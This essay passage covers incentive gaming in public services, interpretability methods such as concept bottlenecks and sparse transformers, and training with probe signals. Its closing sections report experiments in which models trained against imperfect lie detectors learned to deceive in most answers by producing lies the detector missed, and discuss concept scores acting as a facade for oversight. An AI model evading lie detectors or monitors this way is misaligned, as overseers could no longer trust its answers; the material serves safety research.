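A bigger bonus doesn't change the real share. If the owner pays b per point, the mechanic chooses r = b and h = b/c, so both grow in proportion to b. To increase the real share, the owner has to raise c, for instance by sending in strangers with loosened brake cables.

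If c stays low, the owner should pay a smaller bonus. Suppose real work is worth 1 per unit and faking is worth nothing. The value of the work minus the effort spent on both is b − b²/2 − b²/(2c), which is highest at b = c/(1 + c). That is 0.8 when c is 4 and 0.2 when c is 0.25. Paying the full bonus when c is 0.25 produces work worth 1 but uses up 0.5 in honest effort and 2 in faking, so the owner and the mechanic together would be better off with no bonus.

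### When faking crowds out work

So far, a mechanic who fakes loses no time for repairs. But both activities usually draw on the same working day. We can represent this by adding a term g·r·h to the mechanic's costs, so that doing more of one makes the other more expensive. The best choices become

r = (c − g)/(c − g²) and h = (1 − g)/(c − g²).

When g is 0.2 and c is 4, real improvement is 0.96, hardly lower than before. When c is 0.25, real improvement drops to 0.24, but the mechanic still scores 4.05, compared with 1.16 where faking is hard. If g rises to 0.25, the mechanic in the workshop where faking is easy does no real work.

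In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) examined an extreme version, in which a worker has one pool of attention and can move it freely between tasks. They were concerned more with neglect than with faking. For example, critics of paying teachers by test results argued that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the test didn't measure.

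Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, in their model of a house remodelling, the homeowner should pay the contractor a fixed wage with no bonus for speed, even though punctuality is valuable and easy to measure. The homeowner can't measure how much care the contractor takes, and a job done with no care is worthless. The contractor enjoys work up to a point, so on a fixed wage he will put in some hours and divide them between speed and care as the homeowner asks. With any bonus for speed, every hour spent on care costs him money, so he gives all his attention to speed.

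The result is so stark because the contractor can move hours freely between the tasks and doesn't mind which one he does. A contractor who took some pride in careful work might respond to a small bonus without abandoning careful work. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving one employee the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another employee the rest. In a footnote, they say that if manipulation wastes resources, the best incentive balances that loss against the real work the incentive encourages.

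### Which kinds of effort a score can reward

An owner who can't make faking harder may still be able to choose a better score. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out when this helps. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several activities. The evaluator sees only the results, called features, and turns them into a score. Any scoring rule is allowed as long as better results never lower the score and improving at least one result would always raise it.

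Their example is a class with a test and homework. A student can study, which improves both marks, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Matching an hour of study would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. Studying is therefore the fastest way to raise both marks, even though cheating or copying raises a single mark faster. If the two marks count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the final grade and an hour of cheating adds only 1.5. If the teacher counts only the test, an hour of study still adds 2 points, but an hour of cheating adds 3.

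Now suppose cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. The student can replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of each and use the remaining 12 minutes to raise the marks further, so no choice of weights will make studying worthwhile.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a scoring rule can get an agent to put effort into a chosen set of activities if and only if the agent can't replace some of that effort with a smaller amount that produces results at least as good on every feature. If any such rule works, a simple weighted sum works too, so if no set of weights gets students to study, a more complicated formula won't either. The teacher needs a different feature, one that studying improves and cheating doesn't.

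### What the models assume about the agent

The model assumes that the student knows the grading rule, calculates the best response to it and cares only about the grade. It also assumes that the teacher knows how quickly each activity, including the dishonest ones, produces points. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes some of these assumptions by allowing for agents who don't fully understand the rule, or how one feature affects another. Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that secrecy isn't a reliable substitute for a good rule, because people can work the rule out from its decisions, and insiders will know it first.

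The algebra applies to anything that ends up doing whatever earns the most points for the least effort, whether or not it means to deceive anyone.

People also differ in how readily they cheat. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) sorts public service providers into four types. "Saints" report their own failures, as a London hospital did twice when its heart and lung transplants had bad results. "Honest triers" neither volunteer their failures nor hide them. "Reactive gamers" share the government's goals but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity, while "rational maniacs" reject the goals and manipulate data to hide what they do. In the model, a saint behaves as if c were very large. Bevan and Hood fear that honest triers who see gaming rewarded will start gaming too, so c could fall while a target is in force.

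### Hospital waiting lists in England and Scotland

In 2000 the English government set a limit on how long patients could wait for a non-emergency hospital admission. The limit was to be 18 months by March 2001 and to fall in steps to six months by December 2005. The government published each hospital's results. Managers of hospitals that did badly could lose their jobs, and critics called the policy "targets and terror".

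*Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compares England with Scotland, which had shared England's health policy until 1999 and did not adopt the new regime. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in Scotland from the change in England. If the share of patients with long waits fell by eight percentage points in England and two in Scotland, the estimated effect would be a fall of six points.

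| Patients on the list who had waited | Extra fall in England (percentage points) | As a share of the 1997 level |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6 months | About 6 | About 20% |
| More than 9 months | About 4 | About 35% |
| More than 12 months | 2 to 3 | About 60% |

The estimates shrank but did not disappear when Propper and colleagues allowed for differences in spending, staff numbers and public health. The study couldn't separate the effect of the targets from that of the sanctions and publicity that came with them.

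Hospitals could easily fake progress by suspending patients as medically unready or unavailable, because the waiting time on the official list left out the period of suspension. But hospitals also kept discharge records, which counted the whole time from the decision to admit a patient until the admission. Neither government used these records to monitor the targets, so they provide a separate check. They gave much the same estimate of the improvement as the official lists, which means suspensions can't explain most of it. However, the discharge records omit patients who left the list without treatment, about 15% of those leaving the English list each quarter.

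A second study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), estimated that the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the longest waits by much more. Hospitals treated more non-emergency patients without treating fewer emergencies, and the quality of care did not fall on the measures the economists examined. They also found that hospitals had manipulated the lists by removing some patients temporarily or permanently. The same targets therefore produced both real change and a facade, but most of the gain seems to have been real.

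National averages can hide serious local harm. Bevan and Hood describe an eye department that met a related target, for new outpatients, by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The department didn't have to falsify records to meet the target, because it could neglect work that wasn't measured, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

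Scotland's official figures were misleading too, although its managers were under far less pressure. The figures left out patients whom staff had coded as unavailable, for example because they had turned down a date, and patients whose treatment was a low priority. In December 2002 these two groups made up about 30,000 of the 109,000 people waiting. By March 2004 the published lists showed almost nobody waiting more than nine months, but when Propper and colleagues added the missing patients back, more than a tenth had waited that long. A government can report a flattering record without strong incentives to do so if its definitions already exclude many of the people waiting.

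### Ambulances and the eight-minute line

English ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Unlike the smooth score in the model, this target had a sharp threshold. A delay of two seconds, from seven minutes 59 seconds to eight minutes one second, turned a full success into a failure.

Suppose the service gains 1 for each call recorded as under eight minutes, and loses c·h²/2 by taking h minutes off a recorded time. It then gains by falsifying any time less than √(2/c) minutes over eight. If c is 1, that is about 1.4 minutes. So the records should show too many calls just under eight minutes and too few just over, while the recorded times of much slower calls stay the same.

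Inspectors found something close to this. In services with honest records, the number of calls declined unevenly as response times got longer. In about a third of services, staff had "corrected" times to less than eight minutes. Bevan and Hood show an example of the resulting spike at eight minutes, and infer that staff had reclassified calls that took between eight and nine minutes.

Services also disagreed about which calls were urgent enough to count. Some put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in the top category and others more than 50%. There were strong allegations that some had moved ambulance stations from the countryside to towns, where the same number of vehicles could reach more calls in time. That would have been a real change, but it would have left rural patients waiting longer.

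Before the government began publishing star ratings of England's ambulance services, some met the standard on only 40% of urgent calls. After the target became central to the ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70%. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that all four countries of the United Kingdom had the same target, but only England, the one country with star ratings, met it. The others missed it by wide margins. This is good evidence that the ratings changed reported performance, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement was real, because England's services also had the strongest reason to fake their results.

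England has since changed the target. Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* explains that services must now reach the most serious calls in an average of seven minutes, and the clock stops only when the most appropriate vehicle arrives. With an average, services get no special reward for moving a call from just over eight minutes to just under. They have consistently missed the new targets since early 2021, so the records can at least show poor performance.

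### Four hours in the emergency department

England also required hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Official figures for 2004/05 put the success rate at 96%, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had been through the department in that time. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but only a large error in one direction would close the 19-point gap. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so patients' accounts suggest a smaller but real improvement.

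Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when the government measured performance. A separate rule required hospitals to put patients in a bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Many of the reported figures came from the organisations that the government was rating, and nobody systematically audited them, so c in the model was low.

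Yet the four-hour target also seems to have saved many lives. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) used the bunching of visits around the four-hour mark to estimate what would have happened without the target. By their estimate, it cut the time affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes and their mortality by 14%. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that this meant around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13, at a cost per year of healthy life similar to that of other treatments the health service pays for. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, so speed may not be the only reason more survived.

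Ambulance times and the lengths of emergency visits both bunched at their targets, but for partly different reasons. A cluster just inside a limit shows that people responded to it. To learn whether they worked faster or altered the record, researchers need other evidence, such as inspectors' findings or death rates.

In 2006 Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how far gaming offset the reported gains. In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009), Bevan argued that the targets had brought real improvements in care. The hospital studies support that argument, but they don't show that the official percentages were accurate.

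### Altered test answers in Chicago

American schools have strong reasons to raise test scores. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* mentions merit payments of up to $25,000 for teachers in California, and notes that some states made the whole staff of a failing school reapply for their jobs. The education researcher Daniel Koretz, whom Kleinberg and Raghavan quote, distinguishes seven ways to prepare pupils for a test, ranging from teaching more and working harder to coaching to cheating.

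In *Rotten Apples*, the economists Jacob and Levitt (2002) worked with the Chicago public schools to look for cheating by teachers and administrators. They used answers to the Iowa Tests, a standard American exam, from pupils in grades three to seven. Their method flags a classroom that has both unexpected changes in test scores and suspicious patterns in the pupils' answers.

Either sign can have an innocent cause. An excellent teacher may produce a sudden jump in scores, and pupils who learned the same mistake may give the same wrong answers. But a teacher who fills in answers for many pupils is likely to both raise their scores and leave similar sequences of answers. Requiring both signs reduces false accusations, though it also misses careful cheats.

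Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. The frequency of cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. They blame strong incentives, especially those with a sharp pass mark, where a few altered answers can earn the whole reward.

The model fits the other classrooms poorly. It predicts that every teacher will fake a little, because it assigns almost no penalty to the first unit of faking. In reality, a teacher who alters even one form risks their career, and many would refuse on principle, so a better model would add a fixed penalty for any cheating, however small. It would then predict that a minority of teachers cheat seriously and the majority don't cheat at all.

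The method can't detect coaching pupils in the quirks of one exam, because it leaves no odd patterns on the answer sheet. Scores in the remaining classrooms may therefore still be inaccurate measures of learning.

### Automatic air monitors in China

China's switch to automatic air monitoring made pollution readings harder to fake. Cities made the switch on different days. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used 654 separate comparisons to examine how reported levels of PM₁₀, airborne particles up to ten micrometres across, changed just after each switch. Actual pollution should not consistently jump on the day a city changes its equipment, so a consistent jump in the figures suggests a problem with the earlier reporting.

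Reported pollution rose by 35% as soon as automatic monitors were introduced, and it stayed higher. The old record had therefore shown only about 74% of the pollution that the monitors measured. An earlier version of the study by Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air.

The false figures had also misled residents. After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, and such searches strongly predict purchases. Presumably some would have protected themselves earlier if they had known how bad the air was.

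At first this was exposure, because the air had not changed. If faking and real work compete for effort, the model also predicts that reported performance gets worse just as officials gain a reason to do the real work. Raising c from 0.25 to 4, with g at 0.2, lowers the score from 4.05 to 1.16 but raises real improvement from 0.24 to 0.96.

Axbard and Deng (2024) provide evidence in *Informed Enforcement* that the air did improve. The central government assigned pollution monitors by set criteria, which let the economists estimate how the monitors affected local officials' enforcement of pollution rules. Officials took more action against local firms and chose their targets better, and total pollution fell. The effects came from officials whose superiors judged them on performance, and they were stronger where the data were harder to manipulate.

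That last result is the closest here to a direct test of c. But officials also learned from the monitors where the pollution was, so some of the improvement may have come from better information rather than from faking being harder.

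## Models built around readable parts

China's automatic monitors gave officials better readings of the air, but the readings were still separate from the air. The designer of a neural network can connect a record more closely to the system it describes by building a model that has to compute its answer from the record. Title by registration works similarly in law, since the entry in the register decides who owns the land. The difficulty is making sure that the model uses only the readable part, and only what that part is supposed to mean.

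### Concept bottlenecks

In a *concept bottleneck model*, one network scores the input on a list of concepts that people have named, and a second, usually smaller, network computes the answer from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to knee X-rays and photographs of birds. For each X-ray, the first network scored ten signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the second turned these scores into an arthritis grade from 0 to 3. For each bird, the first network scored 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and the second chose one of 200 species.

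Developers can train the two networks separately, or train them together to minimise

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts.

A large λ keeps the scores close to the labels people gave. With a small λ, training can make the concepts less accurate to get better answers.

The bottleneck models lost little accuracy in these tests. On the X-rays, the jointly trained model's typical error was 0.42 grades, against 0.44 for an ordinary network. It misclassified 19.9% of the birds, against 17.5% for an ordinary network and 24.0% for a bottleneck model whose two parts were trained separately.

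The main benefit is that people can edit the scores. If the model scores a blemish on the X-ray as a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that score and the second network will recalculate the grade. When Koh and colleagues supplied the true values of just two concepts, the typical error fell from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3, so the grade did depend on the scores. But one jointly trained model, with λ set to 0.01, did slightly worse when given the true concept values, because its second network had learned to use scores that didn't quite match the concepts they were named for.

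### Leakage

A concept score is usually a decimal, such as 0.03 for "bone spur", so it can carry more information than a yes or a no. Suppose the bicycle mechanics rate brake wear from 0 to 100, and a planner who sees only the ratings orders the parts. If bicycles with cracked frames happen to get 71 more often than 70, the planner can learn to order frames based on the brake ratings. Researchers call this *leakage*, because the scores carry information beyond what they are named for.

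Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used handwritten digits to test whether concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. They removed every 4 and every 5, leaving equal numbers of odd and even digits, and trained a network to score each image on two concepts, "is it a 4" and "is it a 5". The right answer was always no, so the true concepts were useless for telling odd from even. Yet a second network given only the two scores could tell odd from even 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

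The first network had finished training before anyone introduced the odd-or-even task, so nothing had rewarded it for conveying the answer. The leak came from the scores, because a score depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and this distance also reflects other features of the image.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the mutual information between the answer and the scores, given the true concepts. For the digits, the true concepts never vary, so any information in the scores about whether a digit is odd or even is leakage. Without the scores, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about this. Guessing correctly from the scores 69% of the time leaves at most h(0.31), or 0.89 bits, so the leakage is at least 0.11 bits per image.

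Leakage gets worse when the concept list is incomplete and the two networks train together. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, each case had three independent yes-or-no properties, and the answer was yes if at least two were present. The model had named scores for only two of the properties. When only one of those two is present, the answer depends entirely on the third. A network that used the true values of the two named properties had a 0.875 chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, counting ties as half. The bottleneck model scored 0.999 on the same measure, because training had encoded the third property in the scores for the other two.

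Ordinary accuracy figures can fail to reveal that a model's concept scores are a facade. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares two models on computer-generated pictures of shapes. Both had concept and answer accuracies of 1.000. When the researchers replaced the scores with the true concepts, one model did as well as a classifier trained on the true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. The second model's scores described the pictures correctly but were a facade as an account of how it reached its answers.

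### Can designers stop the leaks?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each score to encode its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding anything else. In the worst case, a single score could encode the whole image. They add a penalty that pulls the score for a yes-or-no concept towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. The penalty discourages any variation around those two values, because that variation could carry extra information.

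Such penalties reduce leakage but may not eliminate it. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a design with a leakage penalty reduced task leakage by 30%, from 0.208 to 0.145, and halved the error in the concepts.

Some researchers doubt that designers should try to remove all leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model restricted to them will often be too inaccurate to use. A strict bottleneck with only 22 bird attributes identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while a model with the same attributes and 500 extra unnamed values identified 73.3%.

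Espinosa Zarlenga trained the leaky model to give the right answer both before and after someone replaced its scores with the true concepts. The model then responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five values with the most weight in its answer for each species were also in the strict model's top five. This is good evidence that the leaky model uses its named concepts much as the strict one does. But its extra 26 points of accuracy depend on information that the 22 names don't cover, so an overseer who reads only the named scores sees only part of the basis for its answers.

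### Softmax linear units

No short list of concepts could cover everything a language model writes, so designers have instead tried to make the model's own parts easier to interpret, starting with *neurons*, the individual values inside a layer. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that a model needs to represent more features than it has neurons, so it spreads the features over overlapping groups of neurons.

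In 2022 researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to discourage this by changing one step of the calculation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, multiplied each neuron's value by its softmax, a share of the total that heavily favours the largest values:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

| Values before | Approximate values after |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
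| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

A feature concentrated in one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. This pushes training toward giving each feature its own neuron.

On its own, the change made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored the lost performance by adding a *LayerNorm*, a step that rescales a layer's values to a standard size. They then showed human evaluators text on which a neuron had responded strongly, without revealing which model the neuron came from. The evaluators had a minute or two to find one rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest responses. In models of up to 40 layers, the evaluators succeeded for about 60% of neurons, compared with about 35% in ordinary models. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion weights, the success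 rate rose only from 33% to 42%.

Some of the computation did move into readable neurons. In a one-layer model, for example, one neuron responded to base64, a code that looks like random letters and digits, and directly raised the model's predicted probability of more base64 text.

But the evaluators had judged the neurons' values before the rescaling, while the rest of the model used the values after it. Rescaling can enlarge the faint, spread-out patterns that the softmax has just shrunk. Elhage and colleagues examined a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", and sorted about a thousand text examples by whether they fitted that description. After the rescaling, the neuron's weak responses were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal and the person sorting the examples knew which were which, but it supported their suspicion that some features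 had become harder to see. The recovery in performance also supports this suspicion, since the model improved once it had a route for those features.

The team later lost confidence in the test. A neuron can respond to one thing when it is strongly active and to many others when it is weakly active, and the evaluators saw only the strong responses. The share of readable neurons therefore overstated how much of the model people could understand.

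### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI restricted the connections between neurons. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each block of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with a full network and gradually removed more connections, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. At that sparsity, a block linking 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs would keep about 1,000 of its million connections, or one per output on average.

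The models learned from Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected parts, that could still do it. They removed a part by freezing it at its average value, so it no longer carried information about the particular example. When sparse and ordinary models predicted code equally well overall, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller.

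The circuit for quotation marks needs only 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another records its type. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Gao and colleagues checked that the models relied on such circuits. Performance on the task held up when they froze everything outside a circuit, but dropped severely when they froze the few parts inside it. They also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause errors. The complete model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

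For these tasks, the computation seems to run through the readable part. The evidence for more complicated tasks is more limited. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks to study closely because their circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of work. In harder tasks, concepts were still partly spread over several neurons. The researchers also say that freezing parts at their average is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful to the model.

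A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, removing more connections makes circuits simpler but predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. It thinks the method is unlikely ever to produce a leading model.

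Sparse models might still help people study ordinary ones. In early tests, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

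### What makes a bottleneck binding

A narrow bottleneck leaves less room for hidden information. In tests where the concepts were irrelevant to the answer, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) rounded concept scores to yes or no, and accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. But a long list of yes-or-no concepts still leaves plenty of room. Choosing one of 200 bird species takes about 7.6 bits (log₂ 200), while 112 yes-or-no attributes can hold up to 112 bits. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than expected.

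*Concept Flow Models* (2026) proposes splitting the decision into a tree of smaller choices, each with its own short list of concepts. Its analysis finds that random concepts can preserve accuracy in a single layer once they are roughly as numerous as the dimensions in the network's description of the image. A tree with m branching points needs about m times as many. But short lists leave out more of what the model needs, which was Espinosa Zarlenga's objection to strict bottlenecks.

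The model must also have no other route to the answer. Koh and colleagues warned that if the second network receives the input as well as the concepts, correcting a concept may have little effect, because the network can still infer that concept from the input. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) proposes penalising a model for relying on such a side channel, which improves accuracy at the expense of interpretability. A language model's written reasoning is likewise only a partial bottleneck, because the model still has access to the question when it writes its answer.

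Since designers can't be sure they have closed every route, they also need to alter the readable part and see whether the answer changes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) scrambles the concepts. A model that relies on their meaning should then do no better than chance. The paper's own model passed this test, but an older design leaked strongly. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the bottleneck is a written description of the picture. Adding one concept typical of the correct class raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes that the model most often got wrong. This shows that the classifier uses the caption, but the test was generous because the added concept was chosen with knowledge of the right answer.

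The number of concepts the tester changes at once also matters. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, point out that a busy expert will correct a few scores and leave the rest. In bird models trained by Espinosa Zarlenga's method, they corrected each model's 50 concepts one by one, in 512 different orders. Correcting all 50 improved the answers on average. But in 91.2% of the sequences, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections, though usually by a small amount. Adding a penalty for corrections that make the answer worse reduced this to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy.

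## Training on a model's internal signals

Concept bottlenecks and sparse transformers require a special design that most language models lack. Developers can still read an ordinary model's activations with a probe and use the probe's output in training. Researchers disagree about whether this is wise. Several experiments have tested how it affects a model's behavior, and the results depend heavily on how the output is used.

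### Four ways to use a reading

Training adjusts weights to reduce a quantity called the *loss*. For each weight, training computes a *gradient*, which shows how a small change in that weight would change the loss. A developer can add a probe's score to the loss, so that gradients pass back through the probe and directly change the activations it reads. Alternatively, the developer can subtract the score from the reward. Training then treats each finished answer's score as fixed and makes answers with lower scores more common. A developer can also use a probe only to help label training examples, or edit the activations while the model trains, for example by removing whatever a probe associates with deception.

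A probe's average score for deception can fall because the model deceives less often, or because the same deceptive answers now get lower scores. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write the gradient as the sum of two terms, one that changes how often the model produces each answer and one that changes the score a given answer gets. Putting the score in the loss keeps both terms, while using it only as a reward drops the second. The activations still shift somewhat with a reward, because the same weights produce both the answers and the activations. To keep this shift from affecting the score, a developer can run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the trained model's text. The score then depends only on what the trained model writes.

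### Labels from a lie detector

Developers often train models on people's choices between two answers. A hurried labeller may prefer a convincing lie to the truth, and paying labellers to check every answer thoroughly is expensive. One compromise is to use a lie detector to flag suspicious answers and have labellers thoroughly check only those. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether this produces honest models.

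Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 examples called DolusChat. Each example contains background facts, a question and two answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children by mistake, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident. The deceptive one denies it and mentions that usage is up 12%. Cundy and Gleave trained a probe on 5% of the examples, with the correct labels, and used it as the lie detector for the rest. They could adjust the probe's threshold to catch more lies, but this also produced more false alarms.

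The labellers were simulated with a simple rule that scored an undetected lie 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The simulated labeller preferred an answer scored a to one scored b with probability eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), so it chose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time. By the same formula, it would choose a detected lie over the truth about 12% of the time, but the paper reports 5%.

Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama models, mainly one with 8 billion weights, by two methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the labelled pairs, so it sees only two fixed answers per question. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, lets the model explore its own answers. A separate reward model first learns to predict the labels, and the Llama model then writes several answers to each question and shifts towards those that the reward model scores highly. To check the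 models' behaviour, Cundy and Gleave used GPT-4o, another language model, to judge answers to questions held back from training. Its verdicts matched those of human judges 91% of the time and did not rely on the lie detector.

Whether lying pays seems at first to depend on simple arithmetic. If the detector catches a fraction d of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns on average

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d.

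A truthful answer gets a reward of 1, so lying indiscriminately gets a higher average reward only if d, the share of lies the detector catches, is below 1/3. When the detector catches 70% of lies, the average reward for a lie is −0.1.

But GRPO models deceived in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught less than roughly 70 to 75% of lies. One GRPO model lied in 93% of its answers after training with a detector that caught 57% of lies, and another lied in 8% after training with one that caught 95%. DPO models deceived in less than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates, and their deception rose gradually as the detector got worse.

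The calculation fails because a model's lies don't have to resemble the average lie in the labelled data. At a detection rate of 70%, 300 of every thousand lies in that data escape, and each of those is worth 2. If training makes these lies more common, the detector will catch a far smaller share of the model's own lies than of the lies in the dataset. The outcome therefore depends on whether training can find lies that escape detection, which exploration makes easier.

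At a 95% detection rate, only 50 lies in every thousand go uncaught. Cundy and Gleave suggest that with highly accurate detectors, there were too few uncaught lies for the reward model to learn that they were valuable. With a more powerful reward model, deception generally increased at a given detection rate. So the honest models were honest partly because their reward model had failed to learn an incentive that still favoured lying. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, which could make the same detection rate less safe, although they found no clear trend among Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

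The penalty on drift from the original model, set by the KL regularisation weight β, also mattered. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as the developers raised β. With β below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At a detection rate of about 90%, β had much less effect, and in DPO it made no significant difference.

A simplified calculation shows how β and the detector work together. Suppose uncaught lies make up a fraction q of the starting model's answers. Switching from truthful answers to only those lies adds 1 to the reward but brings a penalty of about β × ln(1/q), so it raises the model's total score only if q is greater than e^(−1/β). That threshold is about one answer in 22,000 when β is 0.1 and about one in seven when β is 0.5. A better detector lowers q, and a higher β raises the threshold. These thresholds are illustrative because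 the real reward model didn't reproduce the values 2, 1 and −1 exactly. The method also needs to start with an honest model, and Meta had already trained the Llama models to be honest.

Even in the 57% run, many of the lies scored higher than truthful answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training methods with little exploration, strong KL regularisation and a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling. They used only one dataset, and they expect the exact point at which deception takes over to differ on others.

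### Choosing examples or adding a penalty

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, used a probe both to label training data and as part of the loss. In the labelling experiment, a small Gemma model from Google wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A probe picked the most and least toxic replies, and DPO trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%. When an ordinary text classifier picked the replies instead, the share fell to 11%.

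In the second experiment, the model trained on the toxic comments themselves. The share of its replies that were toxic rose from 22% to 38% without a penalty, and to 35% with the probe's score in the loss. Wehner and Fritz tested each model once, on 100 prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies. The two experiments also used different training data, so they aren't a clean comparison of the two uses.

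Probes that were not used to train the model still detected toxicity fairly well afterward. They ranked a random toxic reply above a random harmless one about 94% of the time after the first experiment, and 87% of the time after training with the text classifier. The final count of toxic replies was only partly independent of the probes, because the classifier that produced it had also labelled the examples used to train them.

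### Rewards for factual accuracy

Checking the claims in a biography takes research, unlike checking a sum, which a program can do almost instantly. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to check facts with little computation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with access to web search, label the true and false claims in long answers by a 12-billion-weight Gemma model, then trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations.

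One probe finds factual claims, and another estimates whether each claim is false. If a claim looks false, the system prompts Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores, multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, serve as the reward for reinforcement learning. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000.

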